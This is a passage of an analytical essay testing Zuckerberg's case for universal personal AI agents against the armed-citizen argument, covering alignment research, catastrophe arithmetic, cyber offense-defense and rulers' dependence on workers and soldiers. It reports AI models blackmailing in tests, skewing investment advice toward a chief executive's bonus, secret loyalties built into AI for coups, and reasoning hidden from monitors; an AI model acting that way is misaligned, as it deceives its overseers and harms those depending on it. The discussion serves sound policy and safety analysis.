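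Training worked better with quite different examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. These matched the best result of training on test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models seem to generalize to new situations better when they learn reasons than when they learn correct answers.

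The study also shows that a good score on one test can mislead a supplier into thinking a problem is solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on cases like those in the blackmail test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in realistic tests of chat and agents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without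 writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may see less of what led to an action.

There is real progress too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes carried over to tests that the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. But this work covers failures that people already know how to measure, which excludes a hidden loyalty that nobody has found yet.

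Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well aligned but that he is still very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise write that nobody has solved alignment for superintelligent models, the kind Zuckerberg plans to give everyone.

### What adoption by billions would show

Zuckerberg argues in the Meta essay that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, and won't adopt agents they don't trust. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

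This argument equates trust, which is what people believe about an agent, with trustworthiness, which is how the agent would behave, including in situations that haven't happened yet. Adoption isn't even good evidence of trust, because people often use products from companies they dislike. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a critical column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes Meta's apps as more tolerated than admired.

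Scrutiny by billions of people would still be valuable. Suppose a fault appears in one in every million tasks. A laboratory that tests an agent on 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a billion people each give their agents ten tasks a day, the fault will appear about 10,000 times a day, and somebody will probably notice. Zuckerberg is right that mass adoption is an excellent test for faults that turn up in everyday use and leave visible damage.

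Mass adoption is much weaker evidence about faults that appear only in a crisis. A standard rule in statistics is that if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Ten billion tasks without a failure would put the rate below 3 in 10 billion, but only for tasks of the same kind. An agent that would betray its holder only during an uprising could handle any number of recipes and tax returns without failing. Users also can't notice some failures, such as a system playing down its maker's scandals, because the answer looks like any other.

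Market pressure does improve agents. Customers notice when an agent refuses to write a letter or does a job badly, and they can switch to a rival. Anthropic backed down over its invisible limits on Fable 5 after developers objected. Researchers such as Finke and Casper can also publicize hidden failures, and rivals have a strong incentive to spread the news. Customers can then punish a supplier for faults they would never have found themselves.

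But customers reward agents that please them, and this can harm others who depend on the same agent. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company. The models had information that the chief executive's bonus depended on meeting a profit target. Without being told to, they skewed their advice to help the chief executive get the bonus at the company's expense, which a real chief executive might welcome.

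This is partly good news for someone with a personal agent, because the holder gives the instructions. It is more troubling for the hundred households that share a machine, because their agent might favour whichever neighbour instructs it. Hall wants suppliers to give verifiable guarantees that an agent follows its user's instructions and not the company's, backed by a technical design that makes violations detectable. Such guarantees would be much better evidence that an agent can be trusted than the number of people who had signed up.

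## How much harm one person can do

Even an agent that follows instructions perfectly can do harm, because some holders want to hurt people. The fifth condition of the armed-citizen argument is that one holder can do only limited harm, which keeps the total harm from arming everybody low enough to accept. Rifles meet this condition fairly well, but whether AI agents do depends on what their holders use them to attack.

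### One rifle and a hundred thousand

At Madison's ratio of one hundredth, a country of 10 million people has a standing force of 100,000. If one man starts shooting, the police can send a hundred officers after him and will probably stop him within hours. If 100,000 citizens take up rifles, they match the standing force in number, and if a million do, they outnumber it 10 to 1. Citizens can therefore threaten a tyrant together even though the police can handle any one of them.

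Because one person with a rifle has far less force than everyone together, armed rebellion also acts as a crude vote. Rebels with rifles can't match the standing force until 100,000 people think the ruler is bad enough that they will risk their lives, so a grievance that few people share never gets that far. If a new weapon were worth 1,000 rifles, a hundred people could match the standing force, and in a country of 10 million almost any cause can find a hundred supporters. If the weapon were worth 100,000 rifles, any citizen acting alone could threaten the government and their neighbours. The people's total force would be far greater, but they would no longer need broad agreement to use it.

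Rifles are nowhere near that point. A gunman killed 69 people in a little over an hour on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011. Another fired more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas in 2017 and killed 60. A third killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. These are among the deadliest attacks by a lone gunman, and each killed fewer than 100 people.

### The catastrophe sum

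Suppose that agents gave every holder some way to attempt a catastrophe. If $n$ people hold an agent, each has a chance $q$ of making an attempt in a given year, and defences stop a share $b$ of attempts, then the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about

$$P = 1 - e^{-nq(1-b)}.$$

If all 8.3 billion people on Earth had an agent and one in a billion made an attempt each year, there would be about 8 attempts a year on average, and at least one would be nearly certain. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 8% a year, or 56% over ten years.

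Nobody knows the true values, so the table shows how much the yearly chance of at least one success changes under different assumptions.

| Holders who make an attempt each year | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a billion | 56% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | Over 99.9% | 56% | 8% |

If there were ten times as many attempts, defences would have to be ten times better just to keep the risk the same. Having fewer holders would also lower the risk, from 8% to about 1% with one billion holders. To keep the risk to 1% over a century, with 8.3 billion holders and one attempt per billion holders a year, defences would have to stop all but about one in 83,000 attempts.

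The formula also assumes that each attempt fails or succeeds independently. If the defences share a fault, so that they stop nothing in 1% of years and everything in the rest, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 8% to 1%, but about eight attacks would succeed in a year when the defences fail.

The harm each attempt can do matters as much as the number of attempts. If eight people a year each killed as many as the Utøya gunman, and none were stopped, about 550 people would die. If each of those eight attempts could kill a million people, and defences stopped 99% of attempts, an average of about 80,000 people would die each year. Stopping 99% of attacks doesn't reduce the total harm if each attack does a hundred times as much.

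### Bostrom's easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

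Szilard would have had no good way to keep this secret. If he told other physicists why they should stop publishing, he would spread the idea, and if he didn't tell them, they would have little reason to stop. A government could ban nuclear physics, but people would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could ban glass, but broken panes would still be available for decades. Even in his optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

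Nick Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The threat of punishment restrains most people who have guns or AI agents, but it does little to deter this group. A large enough population will always include a few such people, so safety depends on their not having the means to destroy civilisation.

Bostrom also separates how easy an attack is from how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same amount of work could instead produce a disease that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

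The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world acquires far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in an early response, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Ćirković, an astronomer, would rather shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation, which would lower $q$ in the calculation above. Halving $q$ would cut the yearly risk from 8% to 4%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves a large risk.

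No AI agent of 2026 is as dangerous as Bostrom's "easy nuke", but his case is still relevant. The usual defence of arming everyone is that decent people far outnumber bad ones, and that defence fails when even one successful attack would be intolerable. This is a more precise version of Wroe's worry about giving everybody a very big gun.

### When more effort helps the attacker

Attackers and defenders will both have agents, so the outcome depends on what happens when both sides get stronger. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that extra investment on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. In their simplest example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because the invader walks round it, but one along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

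They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a system has $V$ flaws, attackers find $A$ of them, defenders find $D$, and each side searches at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so on average they end up with

$$A\left(1 - \frac{D}{V}\right)$$

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers get 9, because the two sides have mostly found different ones. If each side finds 50, attackers get 25. If each side finds 90, they are back to 9, and if both sides find all 100, attackers get none. Better tools for everybody are therefore dangerous up to the halfway point and helpful after it.

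The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. They also give a case where the later, defensive phase probably never comes. If a ship doubles its stock of defensive missiles to meet twice as many incoming ones, it will still miss some, and it can't fill the sky with missiles because they would get in each other's way.

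*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also reaches a less optimistic conclusion about computer security. In its model, attackers use AI partly to undo the benefit of the defenders' AI, and the more defenders have invested, the more there is to undo. A defender can therefore lose an initial advantage as its own investment grows.

### Zuckerberg's case for arming the defenders

Zuckerberg's argument about software depends on reaching Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase. In the Meta essay, he grants that one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything. If everybody had one, he argues, those systems would find and repair the flaws in everyone's software, making the world more secure than it is today. He points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because more people can look for its flaws. He expects the question to be settled once AI can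 make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

He also expects defenders to have more compute and sometimes better models. The flaw model gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If attackers find 10 flaws out of 100, defenders who also find 10 leave them with 9. Defenders who find 40 leave them with 6, and those who find 90 leave them with 1. Finding nine times as many flaws as the attackers, instead of the same number, therefore reduces the flaws they can use by almost 90%. That is a large improvement, but it isn't enough if a single flaw can lead to terrible damage.

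Zuckerberg also says that companies such as Hugging Face have relied on open models to patch flaws. In July, however, Hugging Face used its open model to reconstruct a break-in that had already happened. This helps a defender, but it is weaker evidence than patching flaws would be that universal access prevents attacks.

The model leaves out a step that turns out to matter a great deal. It treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it, when in practice somebody has to write a fix and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. Suppose that only a share $p$ of the flaws defenders find have been repaired by the time attackers arrive. If both sides find $x$ flaws, attackers can use

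$$x\left(1 - \frac{p\,x}{V}\right)$$

of them. This number peaks when $x = V/2p$. If $p$ is below one half, the peak lies beyond the total number of flaws, so better tools for everybody help attackers all the way.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 40% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

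Whether universal access makes software safer therefore depends heavily on how fast people install repairs.

### How fast people repair their software

Defenders install patches slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ratings company Moody's found a median repair time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for the rest. An attacker who arrives within the first 87 days will find more than half of the exploited flaws still open. In the extended model, defenders never gain the advantage when that many flaws are open. The data are from February 2026, and repairs may have become faster since then, but attacks have too.

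The number of fixes is also growing. Microsoft fixed roughly 1,093 flaws in November 2026, its second consecutive month above 1,000, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026). Defenders found each of these flaws, which is what Zuckerberg predicts, but every customer also has to test and install each update.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI tool that automatically uses repairs to build attacks. Attackers may not need the repair at all. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) passes on a programmer's report that agents could find a flaw before its fix was public if they knew roughly what it was about. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet while they prepare the fix, which works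 badly if a rumour is enough for an agent to find it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase arrives only if organisations spend money on defence. The leading technology companies do, but a small school or town library may not. Poireault reports that Moody's expects AI to make smaller organisations more worthwhile targets by lowering the cost of attacking them.

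Some of these obstacles would remain even if everyone had a superb agent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that power and water systems often can't stop running for an update, and that some depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. They contrast these with Google's Chrome browser, which is harder to attack because it is updated frequently.

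Universal access could still help with much of the delay. If every library had an agent that tested and installed each repair within hours, $p$ would rise towards 1 and the defensive phase would return. This is the best reason to think Zuckerberg may be right in the long run, but his case then depends more on agents that do tedious maintenance on millions of neglected machines than on agents skilled at finding flaws.

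### What attackers have managed so far

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic first gave only to selected defenders. The paper separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at writing exploits, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months.

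Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, people would need to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

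By late May the feared wave of hacking hadn't come. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that many people in the security business had been calmer than governments from the start. That is fair evidence against panic, but it barely tests what would happen if everyone had the model, since few people did.

Restriction works only for a limited time. Poireault cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten. If that is right, anyone could download a model comparable to April's Mythos Preview by about November. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI also cut its estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double from eight months to 4.7, and that the newest models then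 beat even the faster trend. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

At the end of August, the security company GreyNoise watched a single actor, who may have been one person or a group, use hundreds of AI agents running on a DeepSeek model to attack PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. PaperCut had published a security warning four days earlier. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in under four hours, and within about two days had broken into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

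The attacker hit 395 victims in two days, which no gunman could do, but the harm to most of them was limited. It gained full control of the network at only 12 of them, or 3%, partly because it hadn't yet followed up on many of the others. An ordinary web firewall also blocked at least one attempt. GreyNoise concludes that basic security measures still help.

In computer security, agents have already let individuals reach far more victims than they could with a rifle, though each victim's loss is far less grave than a death. The losses could become more serious if attackers turn to hospitals, power or water. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours, and faster repairs are the obvious way to do that.

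### Why biology is different

A software repair closes a flaw for good and costs almost nothing to copy, but defences against disease are slower and more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology because a cure takes a long time to develop and a disease can spread by itself in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, so we can't assume that the later phase they describe, which favours defenders, applies to disease.

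Defenders will probably have more compute, as Zuckerberg claims, but in biology that may not be enough to protect them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some abilities may favour attack even when defenders have better models and run them on a larger scale. For example, a very capable system might fail to find a cure for a disease that a weaker one had helped to design.

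In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology and asks for humility because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

A few quiet decades don't show that it would be safe to give everyone the skill to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people have had that skill and one in a billion of them makes an attempt each year. We would then expect one attempt in a thousand years, so a few decades without one would be unsurprising. If agents gave that skill to all 8.3 billion people, the same rate would produce about eight attempts a year. One in a billion may be too low, since Bostrom notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.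 Waiting for harmful cases before acting makes sense when each case does little harm, but here the first case might be catastrophic.

The Aum Shinrikyo case also shows that a chemical weapon does not always kill more people than guns do. The group's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, while one man with guns killed about five times as many on Utøya. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could have made a group like Aum far deadlier by supplying the expertise it lacked. A capable agent would remove the main obstacle for such groups if that obstacle is knowledge, but an agent that can only give advice would help much less if the obstacle is getting materials and doing the practical work.

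This is why Zuckerberg's main proposal for biology is a good one. He wants governments to limit the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge, and to speed up the approval of new treatments. Bostrom similarly suggests having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a machine at home. Three barriers that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99.9% if they are independent, meaning that a trick that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others.

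These controls keep dangerous pathogens out of almost everyone's hands, rather than relying on a balance of power among armed individuals. But citizens give up very little by accepting them, because a disease that spreads to everyone is useless for restraining a ruler in particular.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a general rule that fits both cases. People should spread a technology widely if it favours defence, restrict it if it favours attack and can cause a catastrophe, and debate it if it favours attack but the harm stays local. Guns arguably fall into the last group, which may be why the debate over them persists. An agent is harder to place because it has abilities from all three groups. A supplier that hosts the agent can block only the abilities that could cause a catastrophe, but once the weights are open, anyone could remove the block.

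### Can police outmatch everyone and still be checked?

Zuckerberg wants police who outmatch any attacker and citizens who can check the government. These aims are easy to reconcile when measured in compute. In the earlier example, citizens had 20% of the world's compute and the ruler had 5%, so the citizens together had four times as much as the ruler. But with the citizens' share divided equally among 8.3 billion people, the ruler has about 2 billion times as much as any one of them.

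But defenders can have more compute than an attacker and still fail to stop the attack. Police who face a gunman can wait for the first shot and then respond, because even a slow response limits the deaths to dozens. If one holder could kill a million people, police would have to act before the attack, because a response would come too late. Stopping all but one attempt in 83,000 by policing alone would mean watching nearly every holder nearly all the time.

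A state with this much surveillance could also see 100,000 citizens planning to resist it. Bostrom has in mind policing acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and few citizens would object to that aim. But the same surveillance works just as well against acts that most people support, and the ruler decides which acts to target. It would also rule out the private mode that Zuckerberg promises.

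The two aims are much easier to reconcile if other defences limit the harm each holder can do. Repaired software, controls on dangerous materials and quick treatments all do this without anyone having to read people's conversations with their agents. The police could then go back to responding after a crime, as they do with rifles. Zuckerberg proposes several of these measures. But the computers a ruler uses for surveillance will get the same repairs as those in hospitals, so citizens will find it harder to restrain him by breaking into his systems.

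## Rulers' need for soldiers and workers

The sixth condition of the armed-citizen argument is that the ruler depends on the armed people to serve in his army and pay for it, and they can refuse to do either without fighting. If AI agents can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a ruler loses much less when citizens refuse, even if every citizen has an agent too.

### Threats and bargains

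Scholars have two main explanations for why rulers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave ordinary men the vote. One is that rulers feared a revolution and granted the vote to prevent it. The other is that they needed men to fight and pay taxes, and had to offer something in return.

It is hard in practice to tell whether people won their rights by being useful to rulers or by being dangerous to them, because a conscript with a rifle is both. The difference matters a great deal for AI. Powerful agents might help people stay dangerous, but if people won their rights by being useful, they could own excellent agents and still lose those rights once machines did their work more cheaply.

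The bargaining explanation starts with the mass army, which depended on railways. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army mostly had to live off the land it marched across, and one of several million men would have starved. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or a little over 30,000 after controlling for factors such as population and wealth. France had 800,000 soldiers in 1812, under 3% of its people, and over five million in 1918, about 16%. A state had to recruit from almost every class to find that many men.

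Several economists argue that rulers governed better in order to raise these armies. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) gives the abstract of a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that when states switched from mercenaries to conscripts, elites took less for themselves and provided more public services so that people would be willing to fight. Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) adds that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts make an effort, which depends on what they stand to gain. Vesperoni's *Democracy and International Conflict* suggests a different motive. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so an elite that lets them vote on military spending gets a better-armed country.

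Onorato and colleagues measured the size of armies, not the spread of the vote, so their work supports only the first half of this story. They also found that great powers kept a smaller share of their population in uniform after acquiring cruise missiles, by more than one percentage point. That result is less robust than the one for railways and disappears if both world wars are left out. But it suggests that rulers' need for soldiers was already falling decades before AI agents existed.

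### Telling the two explanations apart

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations against each other in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. If rulers were bargaining, conscription should lead to votes for men in particular, during wars, when conscripts risk their lives. If rulers were afraid, conscription should lead to broader democratic reforms as well, mostly soon after wars, when trained soldiers come home.

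The data on voting cover 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still couldn't vote. Countries gave the vote to more classes of men 47 times. The table shows the estimated chance that a country would do this in any one year.

| | In peacetime | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At those rates, a country with conscripts has about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 9% over four years of peace. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, even right after wars. They also found no link to reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states rarely conscripted. These findings are more consistent with rulers bargaining for soldiers than with rulers fearing them.

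In 1917, for example, Canada's government needed conscripts but the draft was unpopular, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21.

The study divides a small sample of 47 reforms four ways. It also leaves out the United States, where the armed-citizen argument is most popular and where, on paper, all men could already vote.

There is also good evidence that fear of revolution led rulers to reform voting. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at what European governments did after revolutions in other countries between 1820 and 1938. A revolution in a neighbouring country makes a ruler more nervous without changing how many soldiers he needs. Each additional revolutionary event went with a 75% rise in the odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence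 that wars led to reform, so fear and the need for soldiers probably both played a part.

Even if fear did most of the work, automation could still undo it. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite facing a likely revolution prefers extending the vote to repression if

$$\sigma > \frac{y_A - y_D}{1-\beta},$$

where $\sigma$ is what a crackdown costs each member of the elite, $y_A$ and $y_D$ are what each gets per year under autocracy and democracy, and $\beta$ is how much they value next year compared with this one. Suppose democracy would cost each of them $1 million a year and $\beta$ is 0.95. Giving up power then costs each of them $20 million in total. If a crackdown would cost $30 million, they extend the vote. If robots and automated surveillance bring that down to $5 million, they repress.

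The cleanest test would be to look at people who were useful to rulers but not dangerous, or the reverse. British women in 1918 come close to the first group. Ingesson and colleagues say that women over 30 who met a property requirement got the vote mainly because of their work for the war effort, and they had no rifles. People who were dangerous but not useful are much harder to find in history, because rulers have needed almost everybody's labour, though automation could create such a group.

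### Soldiers who refuse to fire

A ruler's dependence on people is most obvious when soldiers or police defect, either by changing sides or by refusing to fire. In Serbia in 2000, security forces disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević lost power.

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that unarmed movements attract more people, and that soldiers find it easier to side with a crowd that isn't trying to kill them, while being shot at gives soldiers a reason to stick together.

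Large-scale defections by soldiers or police more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. They occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, but when Stephan and Chenoweth tested directly whether nonviolence made defections more likely, they found no significant effect. They suggest that in the nonviolent campaigns that won without large defections, civilians and officials may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

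These results count against the armed-citizen argument, since campaigns that used weapons succeeded half as often as those that didn't. The figures may overstate the gap. Peaceful movements that a government crushes in their first week rarely get recorded, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge, and people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless. But the bias would have to be very large for these figures to support the claim that rifles are the people's best protection.

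Nonviolent and violent campaigns have both become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads, reports that about 90% of mass movements that demanded democracy have been defeated since 2010.

Chenoweth blames movements' recent failures more on the movements themselves than on governments, which have learned to infiltrate them and provoke them into violence. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. If Chenoweth is right, people have been making less use of strikes, their strongest weapon, even though rulers still need their work.

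### Three arguments about replacing people

Automation would remove many of the people who can refuse a ruler's orders. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls their refusal an implicit guardrail. Employees turn down illegal tasks, whistleblowers alert the public, and, Fisher writes, most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under orders. That last claim about soldiers is too optimistic. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, so a government can usually find someone willing to shoot, but it may not find enough people willing to keep shooting at a very large crowd.

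Three works from 2025 explain how this guardrail could disappear. They differ mainly in whether anybody has to plan it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about deliberate seizures of power. Plotters have always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. AI that can do these jobs removes the need to persuade them, so a handful of people could do what used to take thousands. The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others then deploy throughout the army and government. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

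*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A company needs staff and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in these roles, companies that refuse to use it will lose business and states that refuse will fall behind their rivals, so both will replace people even if nobody wants the overall result. They will then have less reason to care what people want. These changes also reinforce one another, because companies that earn their money from AI will lobby for laws that suit it. People might keep the vote throughout, but voting might give them less and less influence.

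Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* focuses on incentives. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse governments. A ruler who depends on taxes has a selfish reason to build schools and roads, because they help people earn more and pay more tax, while a ruler who lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and roads. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on every country. They predict that companies will stop hiring beginners, then replace more senior staff, until most income comes from owning AI rather than from working. Those in power would then get little return from investing in ordinary people.

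All three are forecasts. The resource curse is the closest thing to a historical test of them, and it partly supports them. Many oil states are autocracies that spend heavily on their police, but Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. Its institutions were already strong by then, which suggests that it matters whether strong institutions come before the oil money.

### Why a personal agent doesn't restore the bargain

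One response is to give everyone an agent so that people stay useful. Drago and Laine want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Whether this restores people's bargaining power depends on what the ruler would lose if people stopped working.

Suppose a ruler collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If half the workers went on strike for a year, he would lose $40 billion, so he should accept any demand that costs him less than that. If he instead collected $290 billion a year from automated industry and only $10 billion from people's work, the same strike would cost him $5 billion, less than 2% of his revenue.

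Then everyone gets a personal agent and earns three times as much. People's work now brings in $30 billion, and the strike would cost the ruler $15 billion, or just under 5% of his revenue. The citizens are much better off, but they used to be able to withhold 40% of his revenue. The strike would cost him even less if he had spare agents of his own. If those agents could do the strikers' work for an extra $3 billion, he would pay at most that much to end the strike.

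Citizens would recover their bargaining power if the ruler needed their agents and couldn't replace them. For example, an army that ran its software on computers in people's homes would have to keep those people happy. But if a ruler came to depend on agents hosted by a supplier, the supplier could threaten to switch them off and would get the concessions instead of the citizens.

Agents could still help people to organise, or make a crackdown harder to carry out. That would threaten the ruler, but it would not make him need people as soldiers or workers.

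### How far armies have automated

No army in late 2026 could occupy a city without people. Armies have gone furthest in replacing soldiers with machines in the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers in an attack that used only drones and ground robots, but people were steering those machines remotely. Some drones can guide themselves over the last stretch to a target if jamming cuts off the pilot, but that is still far from an army that operates without people. In September 2024 Russia ordered an increase in its active forces to 1.5 million, which suggests that it still needs soldiers.

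A reader of the forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks drones could make rulers more dependent on their people. Flying one at the front takes skill and initiative, so a country would need to inspire a large class of young, technically minded pilots. The reader sees a much worse future if the decisive weapon is a frontier AI model that costs billions, because a state would then have to please only a few hundred executives and several thousand engineers.

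A ruler would benefit from automation long before it was complete. If each drone operator replaced ten soldiers, a ruler with an army of the size Madison feared would need only 0.1% of the population instead of 1%, which would make it much easier to choose only loyal people. According to the post, rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that resentment would make the police readier to use force.

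### Whether robots can hold a country

In a good reply to the post, one reader argues that the hard part of a war is now the occupation afterwards, when the winner has to persuade people to accept the new government. Without that acceptance a ruler gets very little out of a modern economy, and robots are no better at persuasion than riflemen. The reader thinks the same applies to a government that shoots its own protesters, because it ends up having to occupy its own country, and guesses that governments lose such contests 5% to 20% of the time. If the true figure is 10%, a ruler who fights five of them has a 41% chance of losing at least one.

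The reply is that this ruler still wants something from the people. A ruler who wants only minerals, and has robots to dig them up and make more robots, doesn't care whether anybody thinks he is legitimate. The first reader answers that no practical number of robots could protect the mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Another reader points out that the two sides now largely agree, but differ on how likely a ruler is to do that.

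That seems right, and it changes what the objection proves. As long as offices, shops and factories need willing people, legitimacy matters a great deal to a ruler, who has to bargain for it. Once they don't, a hostile population matters only because it can damage mines, power lines and data centres. The objection then relies on people being dangerous, and a ruler who needs nothing from them has less reason to hold back.

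Other readers question whether occupation matters, because they think recent wars aim to destroy an enemy's air defences and factories, which doesn't require holding territory. This may be true of wars between states, but a tyrant has to hold his own country to rule it.

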